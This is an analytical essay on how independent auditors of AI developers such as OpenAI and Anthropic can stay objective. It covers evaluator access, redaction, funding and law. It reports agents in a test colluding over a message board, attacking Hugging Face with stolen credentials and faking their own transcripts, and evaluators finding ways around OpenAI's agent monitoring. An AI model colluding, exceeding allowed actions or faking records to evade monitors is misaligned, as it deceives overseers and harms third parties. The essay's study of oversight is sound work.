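The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the accounting profession's global ethics code, divides an auditor's independence into two parts. An auditor has independence of mind if it can reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise its judgement. It has independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would be unlikely to think its objectivity had suffered.

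A researcher who owns shares in a developer might audit it fairly, but readers can't check that and would be right to discount the report. Another auditor might have no financial ties to the developer and still go easy on engineers it likes. Most of the practical rules concern the appearance of independence, because outsiders can see contracts and shareholdings but can't see whether an auditor is biased.

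The code lists five threats to an auditor's objectivity, and all of them could arise at an AI developer:

- A self-interest threat comes from a financial or other interest in the outcome. An auditor might soften a finding to keep its fee. A research group that takes no fee might do so to keep its access, which it needs for its papers and its reputation.
- A self-review threat, like the one at the certifier AIUC, would arise if a group that helped design a monitor in the spring checked it in the autumn.
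- An advocacy threat arises when an auditor promotes its client's position, for example by joining a developer in telling legislators that voluntary audits are enough.
- A familiarity threat comes from a long or close relationship. Embedded staff may share an office for months with the engineers whose work they assess.
- An intimidation threat comes from pressure, such as a hint that the developer will choose someone else next year.

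An auditor who identifies a threat to their independence has to remove its cause, reduce it to an acceptable level with safeguards, or turn down the work. In audits of listed companies' accounts, a firm that gets more than 15 per cent of its fees from one client for two years running needs safeguards such as an outside review, and after five years it normally has to give up the client. A group whose only clients were three AI developers would get at least a third of its fees from one of them.

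The code binds accountants and not research groups such as METR, but readers can apply the same tests to both.

A developer can also mislead an auditor whose judgement is sound by choosing whom the auditor interviews. Suppose 50 engineers work on a monitoring system, and five of them know that it fails at weekends and would say so if asked. If the auditor interviews ten of the 50 at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the five is about 69 per cent. If the developer picks the ten, it can reduce that chance to zero. The auditor would then report honestly on ten reassuring interviews but reach the wrong conclusion about the system.

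### The METR and Redwood pilot

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for ways around the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, states that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

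The evaluators found several weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid monitoring or security limits, and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, as they could in some earlier evaluations. METR did say that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Readers therefore can't tell how important the missing findings are.

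OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every weakness affecting its deployed safeguards. The evaluators had not verified this, so it remains a statement by management. They also examined the system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how to get past a working monitor would help attackers, and perhaps future agents. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relayed a CNBC report, the evaluators described the pilot as a trial of what deep access could look like, not an attempt to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. They expected to disclose more in future.

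OpenAI could have protected the same secrets and still let the evaluators describe what it removed, an arrangement it had accepted for another investigation that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and METR and Redwood spent six days on site investigating. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their August report, but METR (2026) worked with OpenAI on wording to describe the redactions. METR also stated at the top of the report whether it thought OpenAI had removed anything important that the two could not agree how to describe.

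OpenAI also commented on the draft of that report, and METR changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Auditors routinely show clients a draft so that the clients can correct errors of fact. Changes to emphasis and tone are harder to justify, because readers of a report without significance ratings use emphasis and tone to judge what is serious. To its credit, METR disclosed these edits, but outsiders cannot compare the two drafts.

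Both teams reported problems that OpenAI would presumably have preferred not to have, which is some evidence of independence of mind. The pilot's conditions gave readers much less reason to be confident about independence in appearance.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's deal with METR

In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same on 12 September.

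In October Anthropic announced a deal that would give METR's staff "employee-like access" to hardware, office space, internal tools and systems. Anthropic said its employees should share information with them. It excluded some categories of information it considered especially likely to leak, including model architectures.

A model's architecture, or internal design, can affect whether people can follow its reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning in words that a monitor can read, but a different design might do more of the reasoning internally. METR could therefore have most of an employee's access and still have to judge how far to trust a model's written reasoning without knowing its architecture. How much this matters depends on what Anthropic builds next, which would be harder for METR to find out if its access excluded architecture.

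Some of this work predates the pledge. METR lists a three-week exercise, published in March, in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The October deal could turn occasional exercises like this into a standing arrangement. But access doesn't determine what METR can tell the public, and the value of that access to outsiders will depend on the reports that follow.

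### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo and Transluce described the terms of their agreements most fully.

| Term | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
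| Access | Code, data, training results and saved model versions, for agreed claims, models and periods | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Choice of staff | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, and Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team | Not reported |
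| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| What employees say | Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI, or its own proof, to publish it | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
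| Conflicts of interest | Apollo's own policy excludes staff with a financial interest in the company | METR's own policy is to disclose conflicts it cannot remove | OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts | Not reported |
| Cooling-off period | None reported | None reported | None in its published terms | None reported |
| Disputes | Not reported | Not reported | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and a board committee | Not reported |

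Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Under the attestation rule, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because one person's memory can be wrong, but it lets the developer decide which spoken evidence readers will see. A reader who learns that OpenAI "declined an attestation" about monitoring would have to guess whether the subject was a weekend without the monitor or a trivial error. OpenAI said it also has a process for assessors to get statements from the company about things they learn informally.

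Apollo's ban on redacting a finding for being unfavourable is one of the strongest protections in the table. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports a similar promise about access, under which OpenAI may withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it might look bad. But the same fact can be both confidential and embarrassing, such as a security flaw in a monitor. In the process Transluce describes, only OpenAI and the foundation that oversees it decide which reason prevailed, though the board committee at the end of the process is separate from the managers who want the redaction.

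The reported terms also don't stop an assessor's employee from taking a job at OpenAI the week after the report comes out. Under US law, an audit firm can't keep auditing a listed company if a member of its audit team takes a senior finance job there within a year of working on the audit. A similar rule would matter more in AI safety, where the developers are among the main employers of people with the right skills.

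Goodfire has the clearest conflict of interest. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve training, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal supports Goodfire's claim to independence. But if Goodfire later assessed a training run it had helped debug, it would face a self-review threat regardless of who owned it.

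### Less than an employee's access

Critics compare these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said none of the assessors has access to the messages OpenAI staff send each other on Slack. She added that employees help outsiders notice what they have missed.

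Mother Jones pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that an outside researcher would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine also objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

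Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought the assessors were well chosen, but also concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI instead presents them as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which is much less specific about access.

OpenAI replies that this is a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company is opening some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson added that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI argued that different investigations need different kinds of access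 and that these terms should let assessors uncover failures the company had not anticipated. The assessors broadly agree with the direction. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Reuters reported that the companies also worry about evaluators leaking proprietary information to rivals. METR (2026) tries to reduce that risk by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably ask what would have happened if they had been able to reach its unreleased models.

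That concern justifies company devices, locked rooms and a ban on copying files. It is a weaker reason to deny assessors any access to internal messages, because they could search the messages on the same devices in the same rooms. OpenAI could let Apollo choose the search terms and could have a lawyer remove private or legally protected messages.

Full access would not make an auditor independent, just as employees are not independent even though they can read everything on Slack. Who decides where the auditor looks matters more. Within the one training run it is auditing, METR can set its own priorities and change direction when it finds something odd. That may be worth more than a broader review in which OpenAI chose everything METR examined.

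### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with that person. In a statement on 9 October, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had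 described publicly. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with them. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. All three said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. On 8 October they wrote to the board committee that oversees safety, worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR.

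Outsiders can't settle which account is right. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. But those people had not seen the company's evidence, and OpenAI has reasons not to publish that evidence if it concerns secret designs. A company can have a legitimate rule against sharing its designs in private chats and still enforce that rule more readily against critics.

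OpenAI signed an agreement with METR less than six weeks later, so the fear of losing METR altogether did not come true. The effect on other employees may last longer. An engineer who knows about a problem has now seen three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outside evaluators, and can't be sure what they did wrong. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also identify anyone who wanted to report a manager.

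The accountants' code deals with pressure on the auditor, but here the pressure is on the auditor's sources. Even if nobody could intimidate Apollo's staff, those sources might still tell them nothing.

### Who pays the auditor

METR has gone furthest in removing the self-interest threat that comes from fees. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments. METR gets most of its income from donations by foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models free of charge, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as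 these made up less than half of its funding.

METR can afford this because no single developer's fee would make much difference to its budget. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. Brundage and his colleagues put the minimum cost of an AAL-2 assessment at roughly $1 million. At that price, the commitments would pay for about 70 assessments, though METR also has to fund its research.

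Donor funding can still threaten an auditor's independence, because donors have interests too. People who give to METR because they fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming reports, and METR could feel as much pressure to please them as an accountant feels to please a paying client. Its record so far is reassuring, since it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low while criticising the evidence.

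Apollo Research takes the opposite position on pay. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair wage, as they do in established industries, and Apollo generally asks the organisations that hire it for the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and does not take separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Fees also allow the field to grow, because few organisations can raise $71 million from donors. A developer may take an assessment more seriously if it pays for it.

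Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. AVERI, Brundage's institute, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that when Brundage was asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for an audit, he replied that AVERI took no compensation and mentioned pooled industry funding as one way to finance audits on a larger scale.

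There is little evidence from AI audits on whether fees change conclusions, but a field experiment on pollution audits tested this directly.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, a state in western India, requires its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor. The scheme already had some protections, including a rule that a factory could not use the same auditor for more than three years in a row. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year study, conducted with the regulator, of what would happen if factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

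They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool and nothing from the plant.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
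4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Given those two numbers, an official could learn almost nothing from a clean report. Out of 100 plants, 59 would be over the limit and the auditors would report seven. Even if all seven reports were right, 52 of the 93 plants with a clean report would still be over the limit. That is 56 per cent, only slightly below the 59 per cent for all plants.

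Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, which makes it hard to blame the false readings on a few dishonest people. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

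The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can corrupt an audit and that better incentives can fix much of the problem. It is weaker evidence for any single reform, because the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks together, and nobody can tell from the main result how much each contributed. An AI developer that copied only the pooled fee might get much less of the benefit.

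Audits of AI developers differ from the Gujarat audits in two other ways. First, a second team can measure a plant's particulates, so an auditor who invents a number risks exposure. A second team could also check some claims about AI agents, for instance by recounting the sessions that a monitor covered, but it couldn't check a judgement that a model is unlikely to be hiding dangerous goals in this way. Second, the Gujarat plants were legally obliged to let auditors in, whereas a developer that dislikes its auditor can decline to invite it back.

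That last difference matters most for METR. It already takes no fee, so a central pool would do little to change its incentives, but the developer still chooses it and controls what it sees.

### What a contract can remove

A well-written contract can deal with most of the threats from fees. The developer can pay the full amount into an outside account before work begins, so that it can't withhold money over a finding. The contract can also bar the auditor from consulting for the developer, which limits self-review, and from joining the developer or being acquired by it for a year or two after the audit.

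A contract can solve much of the publication problem as well. It can list the permitted grounds for a redaction, set a deadline for requesting one, and let the auditor mark every gap and say how much it matters. A retired judge with a security clearance could settle disputes faster than a court and more independently than the company's own board. The auditor could also have the right to return and test repairs, so that reports don't have to describe them as unverified, as happened with patches at OpenAI.

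On access, the auditor can insist on choosing interviewees from a complete staff list. The developer could promise its employees in writing that it won't punish them for answering the auditor's questions on agreed subjects, even if a manager dislikes the answer. This would help engineers more than anything in the auditor's contract, though after October some might not believe it.

The hardest threat to remove is the auditor's interest in being invited back. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to do a larger assessment in 2027, but they have not finalised the details. Transluce may therefore have to write its first report while negotiating with OpenAI for better access. There is no sign that this will influence its conclusions, but an outsider could reasonably worry that it will. Signing the second contract before the first report is due would help, but the same problem would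 arise when they negotiated a third.

A five-year contract would postpone the problem further and give auditors time to learn where to look. It would also let them grow closer to the people they audit. Accountants handle this by rotating the partner in charge, but a nonprofit with only a few people who can examine a training run may have nobody to rotate in.

An auditor also cannot learn from a contract what the developer has decided not to mention. Requiring management to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant makes a deliberate omission riskier, but the auditor can't act on an omission without discovering it.

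A developer that finds one auditor's terms too strict can hire another that asks for less, and under the accord both auditors would count as independent. Apollo's norms include avoiding a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality, but Apollo can't prevent one just by keeping its own terms strict.

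## Whether an auditor stays independent when it uses or sells the developer's models

An auditor with a strict contract may still depend on the developer for its tools. A frontier developer's records can run to billions of words, so auditors need AI models to read them. The most capable models come from the few companies that are due for audits. Some accounting firms also sell those companies' models to their clients.

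### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI put tens of thousands of AI agents through a hacking test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, finding out what the agents had done, and reported on their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

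They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were extremely long. If they averaged a million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 43 years of full-time work to read them all once.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. The investigators asked it questions, such as whether any agent had tried to warn a human, and it produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not query.

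METR's free use of OpenAI's models during the investigation was worth about $400,000. That could fund an entire AAL-1 audit, so few small groups could pay for this kind of analysis themselves.

The work was not strictly an audit, because the two sides had agreed on seven questions instead of criteria. The investigators said they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They admitted that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

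One of the investigators' checks would have been good practice in any audit. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to an agent in those transcripts. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and supplied a much fuller set. In that set the investigators found a likely author for 99 of 100 messages. They also learned that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run different commands.

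### When the tool is wrong

Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the AI's output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reported. The investigators gave examples:

- One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An early search for deception missed the faked commands entirely.
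- A later search found faked commands in 96 transcripts but missed those of the agent that had set up the message board.

The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also thought the work could not have been done in six days without AI. Both claims are plausible, so a reader has to ask how much each of the investigation's conclusions depends on AI.

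| Conclusion | What the AI did | How anyone checked it |
|---|---|---|
| When each agent acted | Helped build a method for estimating the time of each action | The investigators hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them again. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds. |
| The final transcripts cover nearly all the agents on the message board | Searched for the authors of 100 random messages | OpenAI had repeated an earlier version of the test with a larger sample. |
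| At least 96 transcripts contain faked commands | Searched every transcript | The investigators found cases it had missed, so they expect the true number to be higher. |
| Agents rarely thought about hiding from humans | Searched every transcript and summarised what it found | The investigators looked at the clearest examples but could not rule out worse ones. OpenAI's own scans had found nothing notable so far. |

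A board would probably care most about the last conclusion, which has the weakest check. If Sol missed an agent that was carefully deceiving people, the investigators had little chance of finding it themselves.

### When the tool favours its maker or its own kind

Random errors can make a developer look better or worse than it is. A biased tool is more dangerous because its errors mostly go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as it reads more transcripts.

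Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face, with a label that made the code look harmless. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

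The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have caught it. They also worried that reading about agents colluding might make Sol more inclined to collude. This does not prove that Sol favoured OpenAI. A rival's model might be just as charitable to any agent whose reasoning it reads, and investigators could test this by giving it the same transcripts.

Experiments on simpler tasks give some reason to suspect bias. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared their choices with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher than people did, and an early Claude model gave its own a rate about 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers thought they had too little data to establish a bias.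 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models to better recognise their own text. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred that text.

These are old models, and picking the better answer is very different from judging whether an agent broke into a company. An auditor should therefore measure the bias of the tool it plans to use. It could collect 100 transcripts from the developer's agents and 100 from a rival's, all containing similar violations that people have confirmed. Suppose the tool catches 70 of the developer's violations and 90 of the rival's. If the records being audited contain 20 violations, the tool will report about 14, while a tool without this bias might report 18.

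### When the maker can see or change the tool

OpenAI's control over Sol mostly helped the investigators. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), switched off filters that had hindered analysis of material about hacking, and supplied a version of Sol with fewer restrictions.

A less willing developer could use the same controls to obstruct an audit. A search that takes one day at the higher limit would take ten days at the lower one, and the investigators' first visit was supposed to last only two days.

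A developer that runs the model an auditor uses may be able to read the auditor's questions. If the developer saw 40 questions about weekend monitoring, it would know that the auditor was examining that subject.

The developer could also update the model between an audit and the follow-up. If the second audit found fewer problems, the auditor could not tell whether the developer had improved or the model had become worse at finding problems. A contract can fix the model version and forbid the developer from reading the auditor's queries, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to comply unless the auditor ran the model on its own computers.

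### Accounting firms that use and sell the models

The Irish Times reported that KPMG had more than 100 AI agents audit a mid-sized listed UK company alongside the firm's normal audit. KPMG's UK head of audit, Cath Burnet, said the agents asked "better questions" in some situations. A person had to step in when one agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. KPMG could compare the two audits because it had paid for both, which it will not want to do for every client. KPMG has also given audit agents to 500 teams worldwide and aims to use them in all its US audits of private companies in 2027 (KPMG, 2026).

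EY is building AI agents into a platform that its staff use for 160,000 audit engagements. The agents run on Microsoft's technology under an alliance between the two firms. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells access to its models, so an EY team auditing OpenAI would need to consider EY's ties to Microsoft as well as any direct ties to OpenAI.

Other firms have dealt directly with developers. In 2024 PwC became the largest customer of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses, and the first firm to resell it. In 2025 Deloitte announced that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 staff.

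Under the accountants' ethics code, a firm can normally buy a client's products on ordinary terms without losing its independence, unless the purchases are unusually large. Selling them is more restricted. A firm may not have a close business relationship with a company it gives assurance on unless any financial interest is immaterial and the relationship is insignificant to both sides, and the code lists marketing the client's products as an example of such a relationship. US rules for auditors of listed companies' accounts are similar, and allow little beyond being an ordinary customer.

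Under these rules, a firm that only bought Claude licences could probably audit Anthropic, but a firm that resold ChatGPT on a large scale would struggle to justify auditing OpenAI. If the reseller made $20 million a year from resale and $1 million from the audit, it would have a strong reason not to upset OpenAI even if it gave up the whole audit fee.

The rules on business relationships are about money, so an auditor that paid the normal price for the developer's model could comply with them fully and still use a tool biased in the developer's favor.

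The code's section on self-review also covers tools that a firm helped to make. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* cites an example from the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies, which represents the main British and Irish accountancy bodies, of a firm using an AI system it helped to design. Hong Tran (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence In Statutory Audit* that French independence rules limit how far audit firms can design or install AI systems linked directly to financial reporting. The same concern would apply to a firm that relied on an agent monitor it had helped to build.

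### What regulators published in November

In November 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, warned that AI could pose a "distinct threat" to their integrity and independence. It worried that auditors would use what AI agents discover during an audit to advise the client, although the rules limit the advice auditors can sell to companies they audit.

The warning is about financial audits, and it addresses what auditors do with a tool's findings, not who made the tool. It would still make sense for audits of AI developers. An agent searching a developer's logs for gaps in monitoring might also find ways to make the monitoring cheaper, and the auditor's firm could be tempted to sell that advice.

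The IAASB published the first of four guides on AI tools in the same month, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The guide covers what counts as an AI tool, who in a firm is responsible for its quality, and how to assess the risks. The series builds on standards written mainly for financial audits, though the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* also mentions other assurance engagements. An accountant examining a developer's safety controls could therefore use the guidance, but it adds no new requirements.

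The guide on overseeing AI tools during an engagement is due in April or May 2027, and the one on monitoring them afterwards is due in July or August. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to have hired their auditors before either guide comes out.

These publications hold the auditor responsible for the result whatever tool it uses. That rule is sound, but an auditor can't easily inspect a model it rents. The law firm RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* reports the concern that independent assurance over other companies' AI products may be hard to get, and that nobody has settled how to divide responsibility between maker and user. When the maker is also the company under audit, the auditor may also have to rely on its client's word about the tool.

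### Developers that test each other

A developer's closest rivals have the skill, the tests and the computing power to examine it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off, and published the results. Anthropic reported that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was overall at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

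Anthropic's praise for o3 is some evidence that a rival can be fair. Each company also had tests that the other had not designed its models around, which makes it harder for either to do well by preparing for the tests.

But a competitor has an interest in the result, and readers can't easily tell which way that interest biases it. The competitor might exaggerate a rival's faults to win customers, or play them down because the rival will soon test its models or because a scandal at one developer could bring regulation for all of them. Neither company would give the other its unreleased models, training records or staff messages, so this kind of testing reveals little about a company's internal controls. The antitrust risk that Crowell & Moring saw in meetings between developers would also grow if the tests led them to agree on when to release models.

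Rival developers are therefore more useful as a source of tests than as auditors. An independent auditor could collect methods from several developers and run the ones it chooses itself.

### What would reduce the dependence

The most direct remedy is to repeat the important searches with a model from another company. If Sol and a rival's model each miss 30 per cent of violations, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). In practice, both would probably miss violations in the same long and confusing transcripts, so the gain would be smaller. The second model would help most against favouritism, since there is no obvious reason for a rival's model to favour OpenAI's agents.

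OpenAI would reasonably refuse to send its secret transcripts to a competitor's servers. An auditor can avoid this problem by running an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on an isolated machine inside the developer's offices. The model's maker then can't read the queries or change the model before the follow-up. But an open model may be less capable than the best private models, and it could share their tendencies if its maker trained it on their output.

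People also need to check a sample of the work, including what the tool did not flag. Checking only the 96 transcripts in which Sol found faked commands would reveal false alarms but no misses. If the investigators had read 60 of the other 1,200 or so, chosen at random, and found no faked commands, then by the rule of three up to 5 per cent of the 1,200, or about 60 transcripts, could still contain them. At a million words each, the 60 sampled transcripts would take one person two years to read.

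Human checkers can realistically read only passages of the transcripts, so they can catch misbehaviour visible in a single step but are much less likely to catch a scheme spread over thousands of steps. An auditor can partly compensate by planting transcripts with known schemes among the real ones and counting how many the tool finds.

The last remedy is disclosure. CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026) sets a modest example by acknowledging that its authors used "AI tools", without naming them. METR and Redwood did far better. They named the model, its maker, its share in the attack, the value of the free credits and the errors they had found. A disclosure for a board could be as short as this:

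> We used the developer's own model to search 1,300 transcripts. The developer gave us free access and could see our queries. We repeated the two most important searches with an open model, which found three violations that the developer's model had missed. Our firm does not sell the developer's products.

The first three sentences let directors discount the findings or ask for another search. If the firm had to disclose in the last sentence that it resells the developer's models on a large scale, disclosure would not be enough. Under the accountants' code, the firm would have to give up either the sales or the audit.

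## Whether law should fix the criteria, the grade and the choice of auditor

The accountants' code can make a firm choose between selling a developer's models and auditing that developer, but it doesn't bind a research group or a start-up. A law could bind all of them. Lawmakers who want outside audits also have to decide whether the law should set the criteria, the level of assurance (how sure the auditor must be), and who picks the auditor. Illinois now requires audits of frontier developers, and California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither state specified a level of assurance.

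### Illinois and substantial compliance

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

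The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the part of the Act on frameworks and transparency. That part lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the developer protects its model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each subject. It could publish a weak rule, follow it and get a good report.

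The Act doesn't define "substantially". The report must also list any material deviations, so an auditor could conclude that a developer substantially complied and still list a material deviation in the same report. An accountant would normally qualify the conclusion in that case. Someone comparing reports on two developers would have to work out which practice each auditor had followed.

Accountants may have less freedom than other auditors to choose a level of assurance. The report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and the AICPA bars accountants from doing reviews of internal control, which would probably push an accounting firm towards a full examination. A research group could do much less work and describe it in the same words from the statute. The Act requires every auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but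 accountants in the United States use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, which were not written for AI models.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General can also request the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary", although the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and may restrict note-taking. The audit provision doesn't mention the developer's board and sets no deadline for the first report, which might not appear until well after January 2028.

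### California's register and voluntary designation

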